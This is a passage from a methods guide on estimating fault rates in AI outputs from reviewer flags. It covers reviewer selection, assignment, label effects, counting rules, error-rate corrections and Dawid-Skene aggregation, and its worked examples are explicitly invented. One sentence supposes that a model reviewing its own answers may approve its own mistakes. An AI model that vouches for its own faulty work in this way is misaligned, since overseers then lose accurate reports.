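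### Recruiting the reviewers

A team can reduce the differences between reviewers by testing and training them. Anand and colleagues first asked candidates to pick the better of a clean recording and an obviously damaged one. Those who passed had to justify further choices using the study's criteria, and then received training. The tests probably removed people with poor headphones or little patience. But strict selection changes whose opinion the result represents. If a team rejects everyone who disagrees with its view of borderline cases, the standard error will shrink, but the flag rate will be less informative about anyone else's judgement.

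Less obvious traits can matter too. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures on greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables from company reports and decided whether the value shown above each table was correct. An AI had supposedly extracted these values, but the researchers had written them and put errors in some. The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had wrong values.

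About 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Sceptics found more of the errors than people with a favourable view of AI did, but they also rejected more correct values. The task had objective answers, and attitudes predicted performance on it better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

People who had not taken the survey performed much like the AI enthusiasts. They were also closest to the crowd a developer would get by posting a job on Prolific, so an ordinary crowd may be a little too forgiving. Hiring only sceptics to fix this would be a mistake, because they also raise false alarms. Asking reviewers about their attitudes before the review would at least let a team check whether two crowds were comparable.

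### Assigning outputs to reviewers

Random assignment prevents any kind of output from going mainly to one kind of reviewer. If reviewers can choose from a list, fast reviewers may take the short answers, and the flag rate for long answers will then reflect the habits of slower reviewers. Anand and colleagues avoided this by giving each listener 150 randomly chosen sentences.

Workloads should also be roughly equal. Many platforms let people do as much as they like, so a few reviewers can end up doing most of the work. Suppose four of the 20 invented reviewers read all 1,000 answers and the other 16 share the remaining 1,000 reviews. The standard error rises from 1.25 to about 2.1 points, as if the team had hired only six people. Riley and colleagues recommend equal shares for this reason, although limiting each person's work slows the project once the fastest reviewers reach the limit.

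If the aim is to compare models, the same person should review all the models' outputs for a given prompt. Suppose ten reviewers judge one model and ten others judge another. Differences in strictness alone would give the gap between the two flag rates a standard error of 2.2 points. If every reviewer judged both models equally often, a strict reviewer would raise both rates by about the same amount, and most of the effect would cancel out. Riley and colleagues strongly recommend this arrangement. One drawback is that someone who reads several answers to the same question may use one to find faults in another, whereas an ordinary user would see only one.

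Dividing outputs into batches and giving each batch to a separate team is convenient, but it makes the results harder to interpret. If four teams of five reviewers each reviewed 250 of the invented answers, the teams would be so small that differences in strictness alone would give the gap between two teams' flag rates a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. If one team flagged 12% of its batch and another flagged 8%, nobody could tell whether the first team had worse answers or stricter reviewers.

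Isolated teams can also develop their own habits, perhaps because they discuss difficult cases or receive slightly different instructions. If these habits shifted each team's rate by about 2 points, the standard error of the overall rate would rise from 1.25 to 1.6 points, because the shifts would average out over only four teams rather than 20 reviewers.

The May 2026 follow-up examined this problem with the Toxicity data, in which the same few people had rated comments in batches of 20. Pandita and colleagues needed 500 ratings to tell the models apart by majority vote when they ignored the batches, but 2,500 when they kept them intact. For measures based on the spread of opinion, the number of ratings needed typically rose from 500 to 1,000.

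These increases are approximate because the researchers tested only nine budget sizes, with none between 1,000 and 2,500. They also compared two analyses of the same batched data, so part of the increase comes from correcting a false assumption and would remain under any design in which people rate many items. The result is a good reason to account for batching in the analysis, but it doesn't show exactly how much a team would save by mixing batches.

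Having everyone review one shared block of outputs makes it possible to compare reviewers who were assigned different batches. If one reviewer flags 20% of the shared block and another flags 5%, the difference can't be due to the outputs, because both people read the same ones. In the study of chemical syntheses, two groups of raters scored all 148 steps and a third scored 95 of them, so the researchers could compare the groups without worrying that one had received easier material.

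However, shared blocks use up many reviews. If all 20 reviewers in the invented example read the same 50 answers, the block takes 1,000 of the 5,000 reviews, leaving enough for only 800 other answers at five reviews each. Even then, each reviewer's flag rate would vary by about 3.6 points through chance, not much less than the 5-point spread the team is trying to measure. The block could identify a reviewer who flags nearly everything, but it could not rank all 20 by strictness. It is more useful if it includes seeded outputs, whose faults the team already knows.

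### How much work a flag takes

If flagging an output takes more work than passing it, some reviewers will flag fewer outputs. In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues required a randomly chosen half of the participants to type in the correct value whenever they marked a value as wrong. These participants marked fewer values as wrong and missed more of the real errors.

They also rejected fewer correct values. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who only had to click, but this small advantage disappeared once the researchers allowed for other differences between participants. The extra work raised reviewers' threshold, which is how much evidence of a fault they need before flagging it, so sensitivity fell and specificity rose, but overall accuracy did not get worse.

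A higher threshold for flagging lowers the flag rate even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose the invented junior reviewers had to write a corrected answer with every flag, and so flagged 45% of faulty answers instead of 50%, and 4% of sound ones instead of 5%. The share of reviews with a flag would fall from 9.5% to 8.1%. A developer who added the correction box between two versions of a model might mistake this drop for an improvement in the model.

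One solution is to make flagging an answer and passing it take equal effort. For an answer about the heating grant, a reviewer who reports a missing deadline could type the right date, and a reviewer who passes the answer could copy the sentence that gives the deadline. Another option is to collect only the flag at first and later ask for corrections on a random sample.

Requiring comments discourages reviewers from clicking through without reading, but it can also lead them to report trivial problems. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues asked software engineers to review four short pieces of code. Comments were optional at first, but some engineers left none even on code with planted bugs. The researchers then required at least one comment, and this rule covered 45% of the reviews. But one of the four pieces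 had no planted bugs, and a conscientious engineer reviewing it might complain about something trivial just to meet the requirement.

The order of the questions can also influence answers. A reviewer who has just answered six questions about pronunciation and background noise may judge a recording differently from someone who has only listened to it. Anand and colleagues asked for an overall preference first and locked it before showing the detailed questions. A team counting flags could likewise ask whether anything is wrong before showing a list of possible faults. Showing the list first would probably help reviewers find more faults, but their answers would be a worse guide to what people notice without help.

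Other changes to the screen may achieve less than designers hope. In the emissions experiment, the rules for a valid figure appeared at the bottom of every screen, but participants caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding those rules. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category. A 75p bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference either. The bonus was small, and most people may have assumed they wouldn't win it, but the pattern of errors suggests that many were already trying and did not understand the task well enough.

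### Labels that name an AI

Reviewers may judge the same work differently if they think an AI produced it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested this with teachers in Greece (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, *PNAS Nexus*, 2026). Each teacher saw a student's work with a wrong mark. The mark was either too harsh or too generous and was labelled as coming from either an AI or a person, at random.

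Silicon Canals, a news site, reports that the 1,339 teachers always saw a suggested mark of five. The fair mark was eight if the student had four of five answers right, and two if the student had only one right. The researchers measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

Teachers corrected harsh marks less fully when they believed an AI had given them. The gap left after correction was 22% larger than when the marks were labelled as human, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. The label made no statistically significant difference for generous marks. Yet the teachers rated the AI as less fair and less competent than a human colleague, PsyPost reports. Reviewers' stated opinions of AI may therefore be a poor guide to how they will treat its mistakes.

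Butler and colleagues found no such effect among 447 engineers at Microsoft. On screen, each piece of code had a randomly assigned label showing whether its author had used AI and whether the author was a junior or a very senior engineer. The engineers gave the code and its author about the same ratings whether or not the label mentioned AI.

The author's rank did matter. Engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they thought a junior colleague had written it, and they also rated the author as less competent. Reviewers of different ranks showed no significant difference in this bias. (Whether junior and senior reviewers flag at different rates is a separate question.)

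The author's rank did not affect how many comments the engineers left. This may be the most useful result for anyone measuring flags, because a comment on a line of code is more like a flag than an overall rating is. Labels might therefore change people's general impression of a piece of work more than the number of faults they report in it, although one experiment with four pieces of code can't establish that.

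Other findings also conflict. Butler and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people trusted authors less if they disclosed using AI, and one at a Chinese technology company in which engineers rated AI-assisted colleagues as 9% less competent. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's predictions, which seems to be the opposite of what the teachers did.

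Some of these findings can be reconciled:

- **Familiarity with AI.** Almost 98% of the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code themselves. At the Chinese company, the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI and was close to zero among those who had.
- **What the AI did.** The teachers saw a judgement that supposedly came from an AI, while the engineers saw a person's work and learned that the person had used AI as a tool. An engineer could still hold the author responsible.
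- **What the researchers compared.** The teachers deferred to an AI more than to a colleague. The radiologists used an AI less than the best possible use of its predictions would require. Someone could do both.
- **Whether people noticed the label.** The AI disclosure was part of a short message accompanying the code, and Butler and colleagues did not check whether each engineer had read it. Some clearly had, because feedback mentioned AI more often when the label did.

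Familiarity probably best explains the differences between the code-review studies, since it also explains the split within the Chinese company. It does not explain why the teachers treated harsh and generous marks differently. No experiment here varied the reviewers' profession, their experience and the AI's role together, so these explanations are tentative.

A warning that the AI can make mistakes may also change how people review. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), 93% of people who were warned later said they had noticed errors in an AI's results, compared with 81.6% of those who were not. These figures reflect what people remembered or were willing to report, not how many errors they caught. Still, a team that adds a warning partway through a project should not compare the flag rates from before and after.

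Most reviewers of AI outputs know that a machine produced them, and a team can rarely hide this. It can hide which model wrote each output, as the broadcasters did with their journalists, and keep the wording on the screen the same throughout. If the review also includes human writing, it is safer to remove all the labels or assign them at random.

### Whether reviewers read the output

All these designs assume that reviewers read what they are judging. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, hired 99 people through Prolific to judge how strongly AI responses supported various claims, so that they could compare an AI judge with people. The median item was 340 words long, which takes about 82 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. People spent a median of 49 seconds on an item, and 71% of the judgements took less than the estimated reading time. Only 45% passed both attention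 checks.

Some people read faster than 250 words a minute, but finishing 340 words in 49 seconds would take more than 400 words a minute and leave no time to think or answer. The researchers had already put a timer on each item to stop people from answering immediately, but it lasted only a quarter of the estimated reading time, or about 20 seconds for a typical item, so people could still skim.

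Reviewers who skim miss some faults more often than others. They might notice an insulting sentence at a glance but overlook a missing deadline, because they can't know that something is absent until they have read the whole answer. Their reviews will therefore tend to make a model's answers look more complete than they are.

Time is still a poor test of an individual reviewer. In the emissions experiment, total time was almost uncorrelated with accuracy. After Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' backgrounds and attitudes, slower participants were more accurate and caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct values. Slow reviewers may be careful, uncertain or distracted. A sensible approach is to record the time spent on each output, choose a cut-off before looking at the flags, and report the flag rate with and without the fastest reviews.

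### Reviewers who use AI themselves

A very quick review may also mean that the reviewer pasted the output into a chatbot and copied its verdict. Some reviewers do this openly. In the Microsoft study, 81.2% of engineers said they used AI for code reviews at least occasionally, and 9.6% said they always did. They were describing their normal work and were comfortable with colleagues knowing.

Crowd workers have a good reason to hide their use of AI if the rules of a job forbid it. The Microsoft figure shows how normal AI-assisted review has become in one profession, but it can't show how many crowd workers use AI in secret.

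Even modest hidden AI use could seriously weaken a review. When several people consult the same model, they share its mistakes, so the team gets fewer independent opinions than it paid for. Suppose half of the 20 invented reviewers secretly copy one AI judge, whose flag rate differs from the average by as much as a typical junior reviewer's. The standard error would rise from 1.25 to about 2.7 points. If the team hired 100 people and half of them did the same, it would still be about 2.6 points.

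The results might not look wrong, because the copied reviews would agree with each other and high agreement usually reassures people. Beck and colleagues give a related warning that when reviewers all see the same AI suggestion, their agreement can exaggerate the quality of the work. Copying is a bigger problem if the reviews come from the model under review, since it may approve the mistakes it made when it wrote the answer.

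Banning AI does not solve the problem if the team cannot enforce the ban. The team could ask reviewers afterwards whether they used AI, and promise that the answer won't affect their pay, but some would still hide it. It could also look for unusual phrases that recur in different reviewers' comments. If many reviewers are likely to use AI anyway, it may be better to let a randomly chosen half use a specified model openly. The team could then compare the two halves' flag rates, though some reviewers in the other half may have used AI too.

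## Turning flags into a rate

The team has a table of who flagged what and needs to turn it into the percentage of answers with a serious fault. In the invented example, that should be 10%, because 100 of the 1,000 answers have one. The same reviews can give 5%, 10% or 30%, depending on how the team counts.

### Three counting rules

A team can report:

- the share of reviews that contain a flag
- the share of outputs that at least one reviewer flagged (the any-flag rate)
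- the share of outputs that more than half of their reviewers flagged (the majority rate)

If five junior reviewers read each invented answer, 475 of their 5,000 reviews (9.5%) contain a flag. Of these flags, 250 are correct (half of the 500 reviews of faulty answers) and 225 are false alarms (5% of the other 4,500 reviews).

A faulty answer gets no flags only if all five juniors miss it, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or 3%. The probability that all five correctly pass a sound answer is 0.95⁵, or 77%. On average, 96.9 faulty answers and 203.6 sound ones therefore get at least one flag. This makes the any-flag rate 30.0%, though two-thirds of the flagged answers are sound.

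The majority rate counts an answer only if at least three of the five reviewers flag it. Half of the faulty answers and only about one of the 900 sound ones meet that threshold, so the rate is 5.1%.

| Counting rule (invented example, true rate 10%) | Five juniors | Five seniors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reviews with a flag | 9.5% | 9.8% |
| Flagged by anyone | 30.0% | 18.6% |
| Flagged by a majority | 5.1% | 9.4% |

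The juniors' flag rate of 9.5% is close to the true fault rate only by luck, because their 250 missed faults nearly cancel their 225 false alarms. If the developer halved the number of faulty answers to 50, the juniors would still flag 7.25% of reviews, so their flag rate would fall by less than a quarter.

The any-flag rate also depends heavily on how many people read each answer:

| Reviewers per answer | Juniors, anyone | Juniors, majority | Seniors, anyone | Seniors, majority |
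|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 30.0% | 5.1% | 18.6% | 9.4% |
| 11 | 48.8% | 5.0% | 27.9% | 9.9% |
| 21 | 69.3% | 5.0% | 41.1% | 10.0% |

These figures assume that reviewers err independently. Real reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same answers, so the any-flag rate rises more slowly with more reviewers than these figures suggest. It still rises, so the any-flag rates of two models aren't comparable if three people read each answer from one and eight read each answer from the other.

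Adding seniors brings the majority rate closer to the truth, while adding juniors leaves it at 5%, because each junior has only an even chance of seeing a fault. If juniors caught fewer than half the faults, a larger panel of them would do worse than a single junior. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect among students who sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average. Majority votes missed more, and the miss rate rose as the researchers increased the number of votes per image from one to seven.

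The share of reviews that raise a flag is usually the best starting point for an overall rate, because it doesn't depend on panel size and is simple to correct. The any-flag rule is more useful for choosing which outputs an expert should check, since it misses few faults. A majority rule suits a team that will act on every flagged output and needs to keep false alarms low.

### Correcting for known error rates

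If the team knows its reviewers' sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards from the flag rate to the true fault rate. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) derive it in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Flags come from faulty outputs that reviewers catch and from sound outputs that they wrongly flag:

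> flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

> flag rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

> true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the juniors this is (0.095 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.50 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.045 ÷ 0.45, or 10%. For the seniors it is (0.098 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.078 ÷ 0.78, also 10%. The two groups missed different numbers of faults, but their corrected rates are the same.

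The formula also works for AI judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it. Kim and colleagues used it when GPT-5.4 judged which pairs of peer-review criticisms made the same point. They tested the model on 164 pairs that people had already judged and found a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968.

The flag rate and the error rates must be measured in the same unit. If a team put the juniors' any-flag rate of 30% into the formula with the sensitivity and specificity of a single review, it would get (0.30 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.45, or 56%. With the any-flag rule's own sensitivity (0.969) and specificity (0.774), the formula gives 10% again. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on an AI judge that monitored customer transactions, describes a milder case of the same problem. The researchers knew that the judge could recognise about one in five kinds of failure,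 but they needed its sensitivity for single turns of a conversation. They therefore treat their corrected figures as rough orders of magnitude.

In one batch that judge flagged nothing. No correction can recover the true fault rate there, because a reviewer who misses most faults could flag nothing across a wide range of true rates.

The correction also magnifies uncertainty, because it divides any error in the flag rate by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.45 for juniors. With 20 juniors, the standard error of the raw rate was 1.25 percentage points. If the team corrects that rate using average error rates for juniors in general, the standard error becomes 1.25 ÷ 0.45, or 2.8 points, and the 95% range runs from about 5% to 15%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the results become unstable when the divisor is small. For a reviewer with a sensitivity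 of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.8, the divisor is 0.1, so a one-point error in the flag rate would move the corrected rate by ten points. If the divisor is zero, reviewers flag sound and faulty outputs at the same rate, and their flags contain no information about the true rate.

### When faults are rare

In practice the team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity too, and small mistakes in specificity do the most damage. Suppose the team measures the juniors' specificity as 94% or 96% when it is really 95%:

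| Specificity used in the formula | Corrected rate if 10% of answers are faulty | Corrected rate if 1% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 8.0% | −1.3% |
| 95% (correct) | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| 96% | 12.0% | 3.2% |

A one-point mistake is tolerable when the true rate is 10%, but when the true rate is 1%, the result is either three times too high or below zero. At 1%, 91% of the juniors' flags would be false alarms, so the correction has to subtract nearly all of the flags to estimate the few that are real.

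To measure specificity this well, a team needs many outputs already known to be sound. With 100 reviews of sound outputs, an estimate of 95% has a standard error of 2.2 points. Reducing that to one point takes about 475 reviews.

Edwards and colleagues give the example of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, of whom 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In an earlier study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given negative results for 31 of 32 uninfected women. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate, because the earlier study included only 32 uninfected women. If all 32 had tested negative, the corrected estimate would have been 5.7%, and if only 30 had, −1.0%.

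The problem is worse for very rare faults. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a platform where 0.1% of content breaks the rules. A labeller that wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content would produce about as many false flags as true ones.

Some researchers replace a negative result with zero, as Kim and colleagues did whenever the uncorrected rate was below 3.2%. This avoids reporting an impossible number, but the zero is not evidence that there were no faults. Reporting the range of true rates consistent with the data is more honest.

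Another solution is to apply the correction only where faults are common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) did this to count crashes involving pregnant women in police reports, where about one report in a thousand was relevant. It first picked out likely reports, then applied the correction within that group, where 78% were real cases. A team reviewing AI outputs could do the same with outputs that a first reviewer had flagged, but it would still need a separate estimate of the faults that reviewer missed.

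The correction also assumes that reviewers make errors at the same rate in the real review as in the test. Epping and colleagues have evidence that the test can change those rates. They ran contests on a medical labelling app, DiagnosUs, in which a third of the images had known answers and players received feedback on them. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the other images. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the known images from 20% to 50%, players missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. A team that tests its reviewers on a set with many faults may therefore overestimate the reviewers' sensitivity in a real review where faults are scarce.

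### The Dawid-Skene model

Sometimes a team has no outputs with known faults. It could still work out who was reliable if it knew which outputs were faulty, or which outputs were faulty if it knew who was reliable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this puzzle for medical records, where several observers may record different facts about the same patient. Their method estimates both things in turn:

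1. Label each output by majority vote.
2. Treat the labels as correct, and calculate the fault rate and each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use those figures to calculate the probability that each output is faulty, given who flagged it.
4. Go back to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the labels, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose two junior reviewers and one senior reviewer read all 1,000 invented answers. The model isn't given the reviewers' seniority. The table groups the answers by who flagged them, and the last column contains information available only because the example is invented.

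| Who flagged the answer | Answers | Majority label | Probability of a fault after one round | Share really faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 20 | Faulty | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| One junior and the senior | 42 | Faulty | 88% | 96% |
| Both juniors | 7 | Faulty | 60% | 69% |
| Senior only | 36 | Sound | 15% | 55% |
| One junior only | 94 | Sound | 3% | 11% |
| Nobody | 801 | Sound | 0.1% | 0.6% |

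The majority vote labels 69 answers as faulty and 931 as sound, a fault rate of 6.9%. Each junior flagged 48 of the answers labelled faulty and 47 of those labelled sound. The senior flagged 62 and 36, respectively.

The senior alone flagged 36 answers. If each junior misses 21 of every 69 faults and the senior catches 62, the expected number of faulty answers with this pattern is 69 × (21/69) × (21/69) × (62/69) = 5.7. The expected number of sound answers with the same pattern is 931 × (884/931) × (884/931) × (36/931) = 32.5. The probability that such an answer is faulty is therefore 5.7 ÷ (5.7 + 32.5), or 15%, whereas majority voting had treated it as zero.

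Adding up the probabilities for all 1,000 answers gives an estimated fault rate of 7.0%. A second round raises it to 7.3%, and raises the probability of a fault in answers flagged only by the senior to 21%. Dawid and Skene described the algorithm as "slow but sure", and this example needs dozens of rounds before the estimated fault rate settles at 10.0%. The final estimates of sensitivity and specificity are 50% and 95% for the juniors, and 81% and 98% for the senior, almost exactly the true figures.

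To get a rate, the team should add up the probabilities rather than count the outputs above 50%. Counting would give 10.5%, because it would include all 36 outputs that only the senior reviewer flagged, when just 20 of them are faulty.

The flags would also fit the opposite result, in which every answer classed as faulty is sound, every answer classed as sound is faulty, and all three reviewers are usually wrong. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, point out that starting from the majority vote almost always avoids this reversal, unless more than half of the labels are wrong.

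### Where the assumptions fail

The example works so well because the invented reviewers behave exactly as the model assumes. Real ones may not.

The model assumes that reviewers make **independent errors**, meaning that once we know whether an answer is faulty, one reviewer's mistake does not make another's more likely. Suppose the two juniors secretly copy the same AI judge, which is no more accurate than a junior. They would always agree and so always win the majority vote. The model would rate both as perfect and estimate that 9.5% of answers were faulty and that the senior caught only 43% of the faults. Further rounds of the calculation would not change these estimates.

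AI judges often make the same mistakes without copying each other. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) lists shared training data, similar architectures and reused prompts among the reasons. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compares a panel's actual accuracy with a simulation in which each AI judge keeps its own error rates but makes its mistakes independently. After allowing for some items being hard for everyone, it finds that the nine judges were worth about two independent ones.

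The model assumes that each item has one true answer, so it counts every disagreement as somebody's error. If one reviewer applies the harm definition to the heating-grant answer and the rest apply the accuracy definition, the model will count that reviewer's flag as a false alarm and give their other flags less weight. Wullschleger and colleagues warn of the same risk for people with valid minority views. A team that expects real differences of opinion may prefer to keep them instead of estimating one label.

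Reviewers' assignments need to overlap enough, because the model estimates reviewers' accuracy by comparing their judgments of the same outputs. If only one person reads each answer, no comparison is possible, and if separate teams review separate batches, the teams can't be compared with each other. Rare faults limit the data further, since a junior who reads 50 invented answers will see only about five faulty ones. A sensitivity estimated from five answers could easily come out at 20% or 80%.

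### Adding difficulty and pooling reviewers

Dawid and Skene's model also assumes that a reviewer finds all faults equally easily. Some faults are much harder to spot than others, so reviewers miss the same ones even if they never communicate, which breaks the independence assumption too. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (2024) shows the effect in real data from crowd workers and from judgements of tooth decay. The original model predicted too many items with a middling number of positive votes. Models that included each item's difficulty fitted the votes better.

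The simplest of these comes from educational testing, where it estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together:

> chance of a correct judgement = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A reviewer with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of judging an output correctly if its difficulty is 0, but only a 27% chance if its difficulty is 2.

This version needs care when reviewers are looking for faults, because it gives each person a single ability. That can't describe the invented juniors, who catch only 50% of faults but pass 95% of sound answers. GLAD, a well-known model from 2009, has the same limitation. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* that GLAD forces a reviewer's sensitivity and specificity on an item to be equal. Their model, CC-Rasch, gives each reviewer a separate ability, and each output a separate difficulty,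 for each class.

Hierarchical models deal with the shortage of data on each reviewer. They assume that reviewers' error rates vary around a group average and pull each person's estimate towards that average, most strongly for people who have done little work. Suppose the average sensitivity is 50% and the model gives it the same weight as ten faulty answers. A reviewer who caught five faults out of five would get an estimated sensitivity of (5 + 5) ÷ (5 + 10), or 67%, instead of 100%. The estimate for one who caught 90 out of 100 would fall only from 90% to 86%, because there is much more evidence about them.

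*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020), which documents a software package for these models, describes the hierarchical version as a compromise between treating every reviewer separately and treating them all as one person. It cites simulations and examples from 2018 in which this version generally made better predictions than the original. A Bayesian version also gives the team a range of plausible values for the fault rate and for each reviewer. These ranges depend on the model's assumptions, so they won't show that two reviewers are copying the same chatbot.

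### Comparisons with majority vote

Wullschleger and colleagues compared these methods on six sets of crowd labels for which experts had confirmed the right answers. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of a category's items that the method finds with the share of items it puts in that category that belong there. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Labels per item | Spread of workers' accuracy (standard deviation, points) | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene |
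|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music genres | 4 | 24 | 0.694 | 0.771 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 6 | 17 | 0.889 | 0.915 |
| Lookalike animals | 5 | 15 | 0.812 | 0.843 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 10 | 12 | 0.917 | 0.929 |
| Everyday images, first set | 51 | 6 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Everyday images, second set | 3 | 6 | 0.912 | 0.908 |

Dawid-Skene helped most where workers differed widely in accuracy. This makes sense, because the model improves on a majority vote by giving reliable workers more weight, which helps little when everyone is about equally reliable. Models that account for item difficulty scored best on four of the six tasks, but only by small margins over the next-best method.

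Flagging faults is harder than most of these tasks because faults are usually rare. Singer and colleagues compared how well each method found items of the rarer class in 16 datasets with two possible labels. On average, majority voting found 73% of those items, GLAD 72%, Dawid-Skene 81% and CC-Rasch 86%.

Finding more rare items doesn't necessarily make the rate more accurate, because a method can find more of them by flagging more items overall. On one dataset about products, CC-Rasch found 83% of the rare items and Dawid-Skene only 64%, but CC-Rasch's F1 was much lower (0.707 against 0.843). A team that counted CC-Rasch's labels would probably have overestimated how common the rare class was, so Dawid-Skene may be safer for estimating a flag rate.

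The evidence is mixed when each output has only a few reviews. In Singer and colleagues' two yes-or-no datasets with fewer than five labels per item, Dawid-Skene found slightly more of the rare items than majority vote in one (64% against 61%) and fewer in the other (60% against 80%). In their three datasets with more than two possible answers and equally few labels per item, it found more (90% against 83%). *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) also reports that Dawid-Skene was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority vote with three, five or seven votes per item. The advantage grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms, as the invented juniors do.

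That study simulated votes from annotators who made their errors independently, as the model assumes, so its result is probably close to the best a team could hope for. Singer and colleagues' five real datasets are too few to settle how well the method works with three or four reviews.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the majority vote. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) used it to combine labels from eleven language models because it is easy to understand and has no settings to tune. The paper cites earlier studies in which majority voting beat more complex models on panels of 10 to 20 fairly good annotators. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests using Dawid-Skene or GLAD when annotators often disagree, some annotators seem systematically biased, or items vary in difficulty.

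A mixed pool of juniors and seniors fits that description, so Dawid-Skene is worth trying if each output has at least five reviews. But a majority vote can't correct for faults that most reviewers miss, and Dawid-Skene can do so only if its assumptions hold. A few hundred outputs with known faults would usually improve a rate's accuracy more than a better way of combining votes would.

### A pooled rate that rests on one reviewer

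A single rate for the whole pool can also hide large differences between reviewers. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which the reviewers were AI models. In November 2026, six models each reviewed 31 scientific papers several times. Human peer reviewers had already found a contradiction between a figure and the text in every paper, but the models weren't told that anything was wrong.

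Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.4 graded the six models' 1,445 reviews. GPT-5.4 was also one of the six reviewers. The two graders accepted 47 reviews (3.3%) as identifying the known contradiction. Every paper contained a contradiction, so 3.3% is the reviewers' average sensitivity.

| Reviewer | Reviews | Accepted as finding the contradiction | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 242 | 37 | 15.3% |
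| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 241 | 7 | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 241 | 2 | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 239 | 1 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 243 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 239 | 0 | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 37 of the 47 successful reviews. Without that model, the pooled rate falls from 3.3% to 0.8%. Six copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 would presumably have produced a rate of about 15%, and six copies of GPT-5 nano might have produced a rate of zero. The pooled rate therefore depends on the mix of models as much as on how hard the contradictions were to find.

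The counting rule matters just as much here. At least one review found the contradiction in 14 of the 31 papers, so the any-flag rate is 45%. No paper had more than 10 successful reviews out of 48, so the majority rate is zero. The graders also couldn't classify 175 reviews, which Zhang and colleagues counted as failures. Leaving them out would raise the share of successful reviews from 3.3% to 3.7%.

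Papers, like reviewers, can distort a pooled rate. One paper accounted for 10 of the 47 successes, and without it the rate is 2.7%. The graders were also lenient. When two of the researchers checked 19 accepted reviews without seeing the grades, both confirmed only 10. That sample was too small to correct the overall rate, but the true rate is probably below 3.3%.

Human reviewers may not differ this much, but the same check applies. The team can list each reviewer's flag rate and recalculate the pooled rate with each reviewer left out in turn. If leaving out one reviewer changes the pooled rate substantially, the team should report the rate both with and without that reviewer.

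### What to report with a rate

A reader can't interpret a flag rate without knowing how the team produced it. At a minimum, the report should state:

- what counted as a fault, including any severity cut-off
- whether the rate is a share of reviews or outputs, and how many flags an output needed
- how many outputs, reviewers and reviews there were, and how many reviewers read each output
- what happened to reviews marked "cannot judge"
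- a range for the rate that allows for differences between reviewers as well as between outputs
- the lowest and highest rates among individual reviewers
- the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity, how the team measured them, and the rate before and after any correction
- the method of combining reviews, if it was more than a simple count

The individual reviews, with names removed, are better still, because other people can then apply a different counting rule. For the invented model, a short statement could read:

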